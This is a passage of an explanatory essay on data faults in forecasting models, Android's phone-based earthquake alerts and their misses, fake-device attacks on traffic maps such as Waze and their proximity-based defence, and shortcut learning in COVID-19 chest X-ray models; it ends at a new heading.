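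Degradation alone is no better as a guide, because bad inputs hardly affect a model that makes little use of them. On the transformer data, GRU had the lowest degradation, 1.064, but its clean error was so high that four of the other six models had lower errors even under their own worst faults.

The clean ranking isn't useless, either. In Beijing, GRU was the best model with and without faults. Even on the roads, the case for switching from PatchTST to ModernTCN is weaker than the 68% suggests, because PatchTST is so much better the rest of the time. If missing data affects a share f of all forecasts, the average errors are

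PatchTST: 0.453 + 0.306f  
ModernTCN: 0.575 + 0.153f

and the two are equal when f is about 0.8. An operator who cares about average error should therefore keep PatchTST unless data is missing in four forecasts out of five. At the wind turbine, where ModernTCN's advantage on clean inputs is tiny, the same calculation favours GRU once the worst faults affect about a quarter of forecasts.

Chronos-2, a foundation model pretrained on a large collection of time series so that it can forecast new ones without further training, did poorly in this test. On clean inputs, it was about as accurate as repeating the last reading in Beijing and slightly less accurate than that at the turbine. On the roads, its clean error was respectable, but stuck sensors nearly doubled it, the largest degradation in the table. An operator who looked only at the clean error there would have missed this problem. The comparison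 is a little unfair because Windmann and colleagues trained five of the six methods it was compared with on earlier readings from the same sensors, though avoiding that training is the main attraction of a foundation model.

*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on six datasets and found a correlation of −0.54 between a model's rank on clean data and its rank for robustness, so the more accurate models tended to be more fragile. Three foundation models, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, had the largest increases in error, averaging 366 to 555 times their clean error.

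A 555-fold increase in error is unlikely in service, because Zhao and colleagues deliberately place each fault in the part of the history that matters most to the forecast. Two of their four kinds of fault raised the typical error of every model by 18% or less. The other two are much harsher. One moves the recent readings onto a new course and deletes some of them, and the other spreads a fault from one sensor to those that depend on it. Forecasts are still scored against what would have happened without the fault, so any model that relies on recent readings has to fail. Simply repeating the last value produced about 100 times the error it did on clean data. Both benchmarks show that foundation models can be fragile and that GRU holds up fairly well. GRU reads the history one step at a time and keeps a running summary, which Zhao and colleagues think dilutes a fault.

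### Training against faults

Windmann and colleagues also tried seven ways to make the models more robust, and none worked everywhere. Two of them, randomized and adversarial training, alter the training inputs without imitating any particular fault. The first adds random noise, and the second makes the small changes that raise the model's error most. These two reduced degradation most in Beijing and at the turbine, where altered values caused most of the damage. On the roads, where missing data was the main problem, adversarial training lowered the error somewhat but made the degradation worse.

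Another method, fault augmentation, trains the model on simulated faults. The researchers used seven faults, such as lost packets and a slowly growing offset, that were related to the ones used in scoring but different from them, so the model was not tested on faults it had already seen. Fault augmentation consistently reduced degradation on the road data. On the Beijing and turbine data, it helped in some training runs and hurt in others.

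Averaging several models lowered the error itself most dependably. Reversible instance normalization calls for caution. It rescales each stretch of history by its own average and spread before forecasting, then reverses the scaling afterwards. It reduced the clean error on the transformer and road data, so a builder comparing clean errors would probably adopt it. But it increased both the average degradation and the average error under the worst fault on all four datasets, in all three training runs. This is probably because a stuck or noisy sensor also distorts the average and spread, so the rescaling spreads the fault to every hour of the forecast. PatchTST includes a similar step, which may partly explain why it degraded so much on the road data.

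### How a dead detector spoils healthy forecasts

Traffic on one stretch of road depends on traffic nearby, so many models forecast traffic at all detectors jointly. The forecast for a working detector then depends on data from detectors that may have failed.

Suppose four detectors report average speeds of 60, 62, 58 and 20 km/h, and the fourth is in a traffic jam. A joint model summarizes the whole network, here with the mean speed of 50 km/h, and uses that summary in the forecast for every detector. The low mean is a sign that traffic elsewhere may soon slow down. Then the fourth detector stops reporting, and the system fills in its usual speed of 55 km/h. The mean becomes (60 + 62 + 58 + 55) / 4 = 58.75 km/h, and none of the four forecasts accounts for the jam, even though three of the detectors work perfectly.

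The median protected the ten thermometers from a single bad reading, but it doesn't help here. It is 59 whether the detector in the traffic jam is working or the substitute is in place, so it doesn't show the jam in either case.

Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors*, measured this effect on three networks of Californian road detectors, which count passing vehicles every five minutes. Their joint model, SOFTS, turns each detector's recent history into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. It pools the embeddings into one shared summary, then forecasts each detector's readings from that summary and the detector's own embedding. SOFTS embeds a dead detector's long-run average like any other history, so that average also enters the summary.

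The researchers set aside half of the detectors in each network as healthy and measured errors only on those. They then silenced a growing share of the other half. They compared joint forecasting with PatchTST, which in their setup forecasts each detector from its own history alone, so failures in other detectors cannot affect its forecasts. The table gives the advantage of joint forecasting, which is the percentage by which its error is lower than PatchTST's, for forecasts covering the next four hours.

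| Network | All detectors working | 40% of network dark | 50% dark | 50% dark, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 (358 detectors) | 42.9% | 8.6% | −7.4% | 42.0% |
| PEMS04 (307 detectors) | 62.8% | 45.6% | 35.8% | 63.6% |
| PEMS08 (170 detectors) | 39.2% | 30.2% | 29.1% | 49.0% |

On PEMS03, the joint model went from being more accurate than PatchTST to being less accurate. With PatchTST's error set to 100, the joint model's error at detectors that had nothing wrong with them rose from 57.1 to 107.4. The joint model kept much of its advantage on the other two networks, so the damage varies a lot even between networks of the same type.

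The repair fills in the dead detector's embedding instead of its readings. During training, the researchers hide some detectors at random, and an added part of the model learns to predict their embeddings from the remaining embeddings. When a detector fails in use, this part supplies its embedding before the model computes the shared summary. In the speed example, it might learn from past data that readings of 60, 62 and 58 at this time of day usually go with a jam at the fourth detector. It can't infer a jam that didn't affect the readings at the other three.

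The new repair worked very well, but ridge regression, a much older and simpler linear method, achieves a good part of the same improvement by estimating the failed detectors' readings from the working ones. With half the detectors out, it lowered the error by 38.5% on PEMS03 and 20.3% on PEMS04 compared with filling in averages. It therefore restores an advantage of about 34% on PEMS03 and 49% on PEMS04, compared with 42.0% and 63.6% for the new repair.

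On PEMS08, the repaired model's advantage was 40.2% with every detector working and larger with half of them out. That is odd, and each figure averages only two training runs, so small differences between them mean little.

The repair assumes that the monitoring system gives the model a list of the dead detectors. When Shabanpour and colleagues withheld the list from the same trained model, its error with half the detectors dead rose by 31% to 38%. The repair does nothing about detectors stuck at a believable value, which are harder to list than those that have stopped transmitting.

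Some networks hardly need a repair because joint forecasting gives them little advantage. For electricity use by 321 customers, it was only 4.4% better than separate forecasting to begin with. An operator can measure this advantage before anything fails, and where it is small, separate forecasts are safer.

### Lost packets and faulty sensors

A wrong reading is harder for a system to notice than a missing one because it looks normal. *Observability, Not Placement* (Aljumaily, Abd and Alseelawi, 2026) compares the two in a simulated city district with 200 traffic counters, light sensors and energy meters. Its models are meant to detect devices under attack, such as those sending false readings. One runs in the cloud, another runs at the local gateways that collect the readings, and a hybrid combines information from both.

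They score the models by F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of attacks that the model catches, counted in ten-second windows for each device:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The cloud model had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.43, which gives an F1 of 0.54 out of a possible 1.

Under severe conditions, the network lost 8% of packets between device and gateway and another 8% between gateway and cloud, and had about four outages an hour. The cloud model's F1 fell from 0.540 to 0.517, while the other two models' scores changed by at most 0.002. The cloud model had no data for about 6% of the windows, and most of the drop in its score came from missing the attacks in those windows.

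Faulty sensors did far more damage. The researchers added noise, dropped 2% of readings and made each device stick for 5 to 15 seconds about once every two hours. The three models lost 28% to 35% of their F1 score, mainly because of false alarms. At the gateways, the share of harmless windows that set off an alarm rose from 0.43% to 2.27%. In a test with about 991,000 harmless windows, false alarms rose from roughly 4,300 to 22,500, compared with about 12,500 attacked windows correctly flagged.

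Much of the loss was easy to recover. Choosing a new alarm threshold on faulty data, without retraining, brought F1 back to 0.48 or 0.49, and retraining on faulty data brought it to 0.52. A simple set of rules scored 0.49 with or without the faults, so it beat all three unadjusted models on faulty data.

This single simulation doesn't prove that sensor faults are always worse than lost packets, because Aljumaily and colleagues chose how bad to make the network and the sensors. They also didn't calibrate the simulation to a real city.

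### How often sensors fail in the field

Simulated faults show what happens if a sensor fails in a certain way, but not how often it will. Windmann and colleagues chose fault severities to make datasets comparable, and they warn that the scores don't estimate how often faults occur in service.

Field studies report very different fault rates. Sharma and colleagues found faults in less than 0.01% of readings in a six-month deployment and in close to 20% in a three-month one. Even a low rate can affect many forecasts when each forecast uses a long history. If each hourly reading has an independent 1% chance of being bad, about 62% of 96-hour histories contain at least one bad reading.

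Real faults also come in combinations. Attarha and Förster, in *Sensing the Unknowns* (2024), aged, overheated and dirtied cheap air sensors and found that no single simulated fault matched the sensors' behaviour. They then trained fault detectors on simulated data and tested them on a worn-out humidity sensor. After training on noise alone, one type of detector was right 61% of the time, no better than if it had given every reading the same label. Training on an offset alone gave 70%, and combining noise, offset and wrong scaling gave 84%, close to the 85% from training on real faults. The experiments were small, and a second type of detector gave erratic results.

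Shabanpour and colleagues dropped readings from randomly chosen detectors, but a power cut can disable every detector on a stretch of road, leaving no working detectors nearby from which to estimate the missing readings. They also point out that outages may coincide with the traffic conditions that are hardest to forecast, and that testing this would require records of real outages.

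## Phones that report earthquakes and traffic

The operator of a fixed road detector knows exactly where it is and can send someone to repair it. Google has no such control over the phones in its Android Earthquake Alerts system, because they belong to the public and move with their owners. Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system* says there are more than two billion of these phones. Seismometers are far more accurate but expensive, and many earthquake-prone countries have no warning system based on them.

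### From a resting phone to an alert

An earthquake sends out fast P-waves, which do little damage, and slower S-waves, which cause most of the damage. P-waves travel through the upper crust at roughly 6 km per second and S-waves at roughly 3.5, so a town 70 km away feels the P-waves after about 12 seconds and the S-waves after about 20. A message over the internet arrives almost at once, so if phones close to the earthquake detect the P-waves, people farther away can get a warning before the S-waves reach them.

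*Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Android phones detect earthquakes. A phone takes part only while it is charging and lying still. Its accelerometer, the sensor that also rotates the display when someone tilts the phone, measures movement, and a program on the phone checks for sudden changes. When the program finds one, the phone "triggers" and sends its measurements and approximate location to Google's server. A single trigger may only mean that somebody bumped the table, so the server tests whether the times and places of many triggers fit waves spreading from a single point, and declares an earthquake when the fit is good enough. It then estimates the earthquake's position, depth and magnitude, works out how strongly the ground will shake at each distance, and repeats the calculation as more phones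 trigger.

The alerts follow fixed rules. The system sends none for earthquakes below an estimated magnitude of 4.5. For stronger earthquakes, the alert depends on the shaking expected at each place, measured on the Modified Mercalli scale, where level 3 is weak and level 8 is severe. Phones in areas where the system expects level 3 or 4 get a "Be Aware" alert, which is an ordinary notification. Phones in areas where it expects level 5 or above get a "Take Action" alert, which fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm even if the phone is silenced.

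The magnitude estimate relies more on past data than any other part of the system. Google's engineers compare the system's results with official earthquake catalogues and revise the algorithm. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reports that the median error of the first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 in three years. Phone readings are therefore used both as live inputs during an earthquake and to improve the estimator afterwards.

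### Why thunder gets through

*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) covers three years of operation, during which the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month. Most were too small or too remote for an alert. By March 2024 the system had issued alerts for 1,279 events, and Live Science reports that only three of those were false. Thunderstorms caused two of the false alerts, and an unrelated mass notification that made many phones vibrate caused the third.

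Ordinary bumps and knocks are not on that list because they rarely trigger enough phones at once. Suppose a town has 1,000 resting phones, and each one triggers by mistake once a day at a random moment. The town would average about 0.12 false triggers every ten seconds. If the server required ten triggers within ten seconds, chance alone would produce a false earthquake report in that town about once in three billion years.

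The calculation assumes that the phones trigger independently. A thunderclap breaks that assumption because it can shake hundreds of them within a few seconds, and adding more phones doesn't help. The pattern of triggers can help. Sound takes about half a minute to travel 10 km through the air, whereas a P-wave covers the same distance in under two seconds, and a mass notification reaches phones everywhere at nearly the same moment. *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* calls the notification problem relatively easy to compensate for. Thunder is probably harder, since it spreads outwards from one place, as an earthquake does, and the server knows only roughly where each phone is.

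A fourth false alarm came after the three-year study period. At about 2 a.m. on 14 February 2025, phones in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro warned of a magnitude 5.5 earthquake off the Brazilian coast. Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025) reports that Brazil's seismographic network, which can register tremors below magnitude 2, recorded nothing. The network's coordinator suspected that Google had not calibrated the system properly for Brazil. Google apologised and switched off the alerts nationwide.

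Bonggolto, in *Google shuts down its earthquake alerts in Brazil after a warning failure*, attributes the failure to offshore activity that confused the system. Google's statement to The Verge mentions only signals "from devices near the coast" and an investigation, and doesn't explain what caused the signals.

False alarms also make up a larger share of alerts where real earthquakes are rare. Suppose thunder and similar causes produce one false alert every ten years in each of two regions. If the first region has 20 real alerts a year, about one alert in 200 is false. If the second has one real alert every 50 years, five out of six are false. The worldwide average of three errors in 1,279 is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate in Brazil.

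Better sensors don't remove the problem, because a system can misinterpret real ground motion. On 26 October 2024, Israel's official warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people, according to Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*.

### The earthquake that the system underestimated

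The false alarms did much less harm than the failure to alert more than a few people to a major earthquake. At 04:17 on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Türkiye. The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that Google's system estimated its magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. An earthquake releases about 32 times as much energy with each whole step in magnitude, so the system underestimated the energy by a factor of more than 20,000.

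The system then applied its fixed rules to the wrong magnitude estimate of 4.9. An earthquake that size causes strong shaking only over a small area, so the system sent just 469 Take Action alerts. Ten million people within 158 km could have received one, with up to 35 seconds to find safety. About half a million got the quieter Be Aware alert, which doesn't override a phone's Do Not Disturb setting and would not have woken most sleepers. For a second large earthquake later that day, the system sent 8,158 Take Action alerts and just under four million Be Aware alerts. The two earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people in Türkiye and Syria.

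Google's researchers blamed the detection algorithm rather than the phones. When they changed the algorithm and simulated the first earthquake again, it produced 10 million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware alerts. Results from Earthquake Network, a smartphone app that people install voluntarily, support their diagnosis. In *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning*, Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton (2024) found that the app could give up to 58 seconds' notice of strong shaking in the same earthquake, so phones could evidently supply enough information for a useful warning.

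The simulation is weaker evidence that Google has solved the problem, because its researchers already knew the right answer when they revised the algorithm. The company had told the BBC in 2023 that the system "performed well", and it took more than two years to publish what went wrong. Harold Tobin, who directs a seismic network in the north-western United States, worries that some governments might not build their own warning systems because Google has one.

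### A real test in the Sea of Marmara

A magnitude 6.2 earthquake under the Sea of Marmara on 23 April 2025 tested the system on an event its engineers had not seen. Mousavi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, reconstructed what happened second by second. The last column of the table is a rough calculation that assumes a speed of 3.5 km per second.

| Seconds after the start | Estimated magnitude | Be Aware radius | Take Action radius | Distance S-waves had travelled |
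|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 4.83 | 70 km | none | 19 km |
| 8.9 | 5.03 | 92 km | 10 km | 31 km |
| 10.9 | 5.58 | 234 km | 14 km | 38 km |
| 12.7 | 5.82 | 329 km | 28 km | 44 km |
| 17.1 | 6.04 | 365 km | 29 km | 60 km |
| 24.1 | 5.82 | 330 km | 37 km | 84 km |

The Be Aware area stayed far ahead of the S-waves, and more than 16 million phones received an alert. The high density of phones along the coast helped. The area within 30 km of the epicentre, the point on the surface above the earthquake's origin, had two official seismic stations and 560 phones that triggered.

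The Take Action area always lagged behind the seismic waves. About eight million people experienced shaking of level 5 or more. Only about 117,000 of them, roughly 1%, lived where the system sent a Take Action alert, and the alert reached them 7 to 18 seconds after the strong shaking did. Istanbul, 75 km from the epicentre, shook at level 5, but the largest Take Action radius was half that distance. The magnitude estimate rose only to 6.04, just below the true value, and even this small error left the area much too small.

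The study's headline result, that 90% of people received a correct and timely warning, therefore applies only to Be Aware alerts. It is also based on where people live rather than on which phones received an alert. Mousavi and colleagues divided the region into squares about 18 km wide and counted every resident of a square as warned if the alert came before the S-waves reached its centre. By this count, 36 million people were warned, more than twice the number of phones alerted, and the median warning was 56 seconds. Among the 67,056 users who answered a survey question about timing, 50.5% said the alert came before the shaking. Within 50 km of the epicentre, most said it came during or after the shaking.

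The earthquake struck at 12:49 p.m., and Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that the Be Aware alerts would not have woken most people at night. They also call magnitude 6.2 a "sweet spot", large enough for widespread alerts but below the sizes that are hardest to estimate quickly. The result doesn't show that the revised algorithm would work in another magnitude 7.8 earthquake.

The alert may have disturbed the sensors. An aftershock followed about two minutes later. The system estimated its magnitude at 4.13, too low for an alert, while two Turkish agencies put it at 4.7 and 5.9. The system's estimate may have been low because people had picked up their phones to read the first alert, so fewer phones were lying still. If so, the system itself caused a fault shared by many phones. The aftershock was also harder to measure because waves from the main earthquake were still passing through,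 and several international agencies did not list it.

More field evidence came from two powerful earthquakes that struck Venezuela in June 2026. In Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives*, Mousavi describes videos in which the alert sounds and the shaking begins 20 or 30 seconds later. The Star's *How some Venezuelans' smartphones warned of quake* (2026) also reports hundreds of grateful posts, though it notes that some of the videos were unverified. The videos are good evidence that some people had time to leave a building, but they can't show how many got no warning, because people whose phones stayed silent had no alert to film.

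### Cars that were not there

Traffic maps also combine reports from many phones, but a false traffic report can benefit somebody, such as a resident who wants less traffic on their street. The navigation app Waze estimates speeds from its users' positions and lets them report accidents and closures. But each phone reports its own position, and software can fake it.

In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) tested how simulated cars could affect Waze's map. They chose empty rural roads, worked mostly between 3 and 5 a.m., and stopped whenever a real Waze user came near, which happened twice. One slow simulated car on an empty road was enough to make the map show a traffic jam. They got the same result on 18 more roads in five US states and British Columbia. The jam stayed on the map for 25 to 30 minutes if no other car passed.

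Where several cars disagreed, Waze did not simply take their mean speed. Wang and colleagues inferred from their tests that it gave extra weight to the larger group:

estimated speed = (speed of larger group × its size + mean speed of all cars × size of smaller group) / number of cars

If nine real cars pass at 60 mph and one simulated car passes at 10 mph, the mean is 55 mph but the formula gives 59.5, so the false report hardly matters. If six of the ten cars are simulated, the mean is 30 mph and the formula gives 18. Waze showed a jam on highways when the speed was below 40 mph. Like the median, the formula resists false reports only while they are a minority. The researchers also ran 1,000 simulated cars from a single server, enough to outnumber the real drivers on almost any road, and the resulting jam stayed on the map for the rest of the hour-long test.

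The false jams affected routes as well as the map. When the app estimated that driving through a jam would take longer than a detour, it moved the researchers' test route to the detour. The jams did not appear in Google Maps, but false reports of accidents and construction appeared there within about two minutes, without verification.

The researchers deliberately kept real drivers out of the tests, so they didn't measure the effect on real traffic. The experiments don't show how many simulated cars it would take to create a jam on a busy city street, how many drivers would follow the detour, or how much time they would lose.

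### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert did something similar with real phones. He filled a handcart with 99 of them, all running Google Maps navigation, and pulled it slowly through Berlin, including past Google's offices. 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* reports that green streets on the map turned red. Weckert said this diverted cars to other routes, but he did not measure the effect.

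According to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020), the false jam appeared on the map only while the cart was moving and the street was otherwise empty. When a single car using Maps drove past at normal speed, the map showed normal traffic again.

A simple majority vote would have reported a jam, 99 to 1. Google hasn't explained the result, but it is reasonable to trust the one car, because a car can't drive at full speed through a real jam, while a phone can move slowly on a clear road for many reasons, such as being in a pedestrian's pocket. A map that gives more weight to reports that are harder to explain away needs fewer honest sources. This doesn't help on a street with no real cars, and an attacker who uses software to fake slow cars can also fake fast ones.

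Google joked that it enjoyed creative uses of Maps "via car or cart or camel". It said it could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries but hadn't "quite cracked traveling by wagon". Weckert got the idea from a demonstration in Berlin, where he had noticed Maps reacting to the crowd. Hardly any of those people were likely to be navigating. Their phones were sending correct positions, but Maps wrongly treated slow-moving people as slow-moving cars.

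### Using proximity to expose Sybil identities

Checking each account separately does little to stop simulated cars. Wang and colleagues concluded that an attacker could fake or cheaply buy email addresses, phone numbers and device identifiers. Being near other people's phones is harder to fake, and they base a defence on this in *Ghost Riders* (2018), their fuller account of the work.

When two phones appear to be near each other, the server instructs one to broadcast a random code by Wi-Fi and the other to send the code back. Only a phone within range can receive the code. In road tests at about 65 mph, the check succeeded 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres. Each success links the two accounts. Over weeks of driving, real users build up links with many strangers, while simulated cars can link only to one another and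 to any real phones their owner takes on the road.

The server then looks for groups of accounts that have few links to everyone else. It starts from a few trusted points, such as hotel Wi-Fi networks with known locations, and calculates where short random walks along the links would end. Most walks stay among the real drivers. If a thousand simulated cars depend on one real phone, only the few walks that pass through that phone can reach them, and those walks are divided among the thousand cars. The server scores each account by the share of walks that end there, adjusted for its number of links, and flags the accounts with the lowest scores as suspicious.

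Wang and colleagues tested the ranking on a simulated network of 10,000 real users and 1,000 Sybil identities. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen Sybil ranks below a randomly chosen real user, where 50% is no better than guessing. With one real phone behind the Sybils, the chance was above 98%, even after that phone had made 50,000 links with real users. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones meeting other drivers to bring it down to 50%. Small groups were somewhat harder to find, with a chance of 90% for 20 Sybils.

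A rule that works while fewer than half of the sources are bad offers little protection if one person can create a thousand sources on a laptop. It offers much more with this defence, because each group of sources then requires real phones and real driving. One drawback is that honest newcomers look suspicious because they have no links yet. Wang and colleagues suggest giving newcomers' reports less weight for a trip or so instead of blocking them.

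These results come from a simulation, because no public record of drivers' encounters was large enough, and real encounters may be less regular. The researchers proposed the method to Waze. By then, Waze had begun to verify phone numbers and share less location data, mainly in response to a related finding that simulated cars could track real users. The researchers got around the phone verification too.

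Proximity checks would probably not have caught Weckert, because they confirm that a phone exists and is at its reported location, but not that it is in a car. His 99 phones really were in the street, and they could have exchanged codes with any passing car that used the same app.

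## Chest X-rays merged from many hospitals and websites

In 2020, researchers gathered chest X-rays to train COVID-19 detectors. Most of the images were genuine and many of the diagnoses were probably right, but the way researchers combined them let models score well by recognising where an image came from. Simon Weckert's phones similarly made a map wrong while sending correct positions.

### How the collections grew into one another

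At the start of the pandemic there was no public collection of COVID-19 X-rays for training models. Hospitals had the images, but researchers needed separate approval from each one. Joseph Paul Cohen of the University of Montreal and his colleagues collected images that were already public. *COVID-19 Image Data Collection* (2020), their first paper, counts 123 frontal X-rays. The collection had 679 by September, from 412 people in 26 countries, according to a longer paper with the same main title by Cohen, Morrison and colleagues (2020). The team copied figures from journal PDFs and used scripts to download cases from websites where radiologists share them, such as Radiopaedia. They recorded each image's web address and, where they could, the hospital. They also warned that the collection was "very biased and unbalanced" and could mislead anyone who used it as an ordinary benchmark.

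Other teams soon built on Cohen's collection. *Can AI help in screening Viral and COVID-19 pneumonia?* (2020) describes how researchers took 134 images from it for the COVID-19 Radiography Database, then added 60 from 43 journal articles and 32 from Radiopaedia. They chose images that Cohen's collection did not yet list, but it kept growing from the same kinds of sources.

Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues (2020) traced the connections between these collections in *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets*. A third collection, COVIDx, included Cohen's images, two smaller sets and the COVID-19 images from the Radiography Database, so one of Cohen's images could enter it by two routes. The builders of COVIDx removed images that shared a web address, but the same case can appear at several addresses. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues found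 two supposedly different patients who were both 28-year-old men with a temperature of 39.1°C and the same case notes.

Images obtained directly from hospitals could also be duplicates. *Analysis of Chest X-ray for COVID-19 Diagnosis* found that some images in a separate set received from hospitals were already in COVIDx. One of the hospitals had earlier given its images to Cohen's collection.

### Test images that the model has already seen

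Developers test a model on images they kept out of training. If a copy of a test image is in the training set, the model can get it right by memorising it, and its score no longer predicts how well it will do on new patients. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, call collections assembled from other collections "Frankenstein" datasets. They found a team that claimed to have tested its model on outside data without realising that this data included both of its training collections.

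A milder version of the problem occurs when different images of the same patient end up in both the training and test sets. *CovMUNET* (2020) used 417 COVID-19 images from Cohen's collection that came from only 255 cases, so a random split would have put many patients in both sets. Keeping all of a patient's images in the same set prevents this. In a 2026 study of eye photographs, *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images*, the F1 score averaged over the diseases was 0.931 when the researchers split the data by image and 0.623 when they split it by patient. Some of that drop may come from a different mix of diseases in the new test set.

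Duplicates are still common in medical collections. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) checked two public sets of brain scans and found that 29% of the test images in one and 66% in the other had a near-identical training image. The first set also contained most of the second, so if someone trained a model on the first and used the second as an outside test, about four in five of the test images would already have been in the training data. A set of children's chest X-rays checked for comparison had no duplicates.

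The number of duplicates found depends on which kinds of copies the search covers. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, also from October 2026, audited what appears to be the larger of those two brain-scan sets, in a version described as free of duplicates. Once the search included mirrored and rotated copies, 79% of the test images were in the same group of duplicates as a training image.

Suppose a model classifies every duplicate correctly and 80% of the new images. If 29% of the test images are duplicates, it scores 86%, and if 79% are, it scores 96%. Duplicates don't inflate the score of a model that would have classified those images correctly anyway, so a model scored on a leaky test may still be good, but the score isn't enough to establish that.

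Software can find most copies. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), an audit of tuberculosis models, used one fingerprint to find identical files and another to find images that look alike. Similar-looking X-rays may come from different people, so the audit retrained the models without any suspected duplicates to see whether the results changed. It could not rule out that the models had been pretrained on some of the test images, because outsiders usually can't search pretraining data.

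### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Removing every duplicate would not have fixed the main failure. Suppose researchers collect 200 X-rays from two hospitals. Hospital A treats mostly COVID-19 patients, and Hospital B treats mostly patients without it. Radiographers mark each X-ray with a letter to show left or right, and the two hospitals use different typefaces. A third hospital, C, supplies no X-rays for training.

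| Hospital | COVID-19 | No COVID-19 | Correct under the rule "Hospital A means COVID-19" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | 90 | 10 | 90 of 100 |
| B (training) | 10 | 90 | 90 of 100 |
| C (new) | 50 | 50 | 50 of 100 |

Training favours whatever pattern gives the fewest errors. If the visible signs of disease in the lungs allow 80% accuracy and the typeface allows 90%, the model will rely heavily on the typeface. When researchers test it on new patients from hospitals A and B, it again scores about 90% because their X-rays have the same two typefaces. At Hospital C the typeface has no connection with the disease. The model labels all 100 patients infected if the typeface resembles Hospital A's, or all healthy if it resembles Hospital B's. In either case, it is right about 50 of them.

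Every image and diagnosis in this table can be correct, so checking each one would find no errors. A shortcut is a pattern, like the typeface, that predicts the diagnosis in the training data for a reason unrelated to the disease.

Many of the real datasets were worse than the example, because all the COVID-19 images came from one set of sources and all the others from elsewhere. A rule that looks only at the source would classify every image in such a dataset correctly. Roberts and colleagues found that 16 of the 61 papers they reviewed in detail took their comparison images from a hospital in Guangzhou where all the patients were children aged one to five. The youngest patient in Cohen's collection was 20, according to Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues, so a model could do well by telling children from adults. Roberts and colleagues also describe a test in which Maguolo and Nanni removed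 the lungs from the images. A model could still identify the source, with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.9997.

Most of these studies measure performance with AUC, also called AUROC. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### What one set of models looked at

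DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested for such shortcuts in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, which appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2021 (Allen School, 2021). Their first dataset, built in the usual way at the time, combined 408 COVID-19 images from Cohen's collection with 112,120 images without COVID-19 from a single US hospital. Labeling every image COVID-negative would have been 99.6% accurate on this dataset, so they measured AUC instead of accuracy.

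The second dataset looked safer because it came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain. It had 1,596 COVID-19 images from several hospitals and 96,270 earlier images from one hospital.

The models trained on the first dataset did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. If performance means the margin over guessing, that is like an AUC falling from 0.99 to about 0.75. Models trained on the Spanish data also did well on new images from the same source and poorly on the first dataset, so taking all the images from one region had not solved the problem. The gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues used simpler models, and when they counted a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray.

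They then looked for the shortcuts. Maps of the most influential pixels sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, arrows drawn on the figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. To confirm that the markers affected the model's predictions, the researchers swapped them between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The swap multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the healthy patient by about a million and divided the odds for the infected patient by almost 300. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, multiplied the odds by about 700. Swapping or moving random patches of the same size had much smaller effects.

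These are single examples, but they agree with the maps and with the loss of accuracy elsewhere. The models did pick up some real signs of the disease. When DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to redraw healthy X-rays as infected ones, it clouded the lungs as well as changing the markers. They concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance.

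### Sixty-one papers and no usable model

Roberts and colleagues examined the whole field. Their review, which also came out in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2021, covers papers from 1 January to 3 October 2020 on detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest X-rays or CT scans. The preprint's search found 2,212 papers, or 2,150 without repeats. Titles and abstracts reduced these to 415, and reading the full texts left 319. (The journal's final count differs slightly from the preprint's.)

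The reviewers then checked whether the papers gave enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. Deep-learning papers had to meet eight requirements from a checklist called CLAIM. Papers using older methods had to score at least 6 out of 36 on a radiology quality scale. Only 61 papers passed. Among the deep-learning papers that failed, 61% didn't adequately explain how the researchers chose the final model, and 58% didn't adequately explain how they prepared the images.

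The reviewers then used a tool called PROBAST to judge the risk of bias in four areas: the patients, the inputs, the diagnoses and the analysis. In 54 of the 61 papers the risk was high in at least one area, and in the other seven it was unclear in at least one. Only 12 papers tested a model on data from truly separate sources. The reviewers concluded that none of the models had potential clinical use.

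That verdict is well supported for the 61 papers but less so for the 258 that failed the documentation check, because a badly described model can still work. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that this check excluded several high-quality papers. Still, a hospital couldn't have safely relied on a model that nobody outside the team could check.

### Do newer models still use shortcuts?

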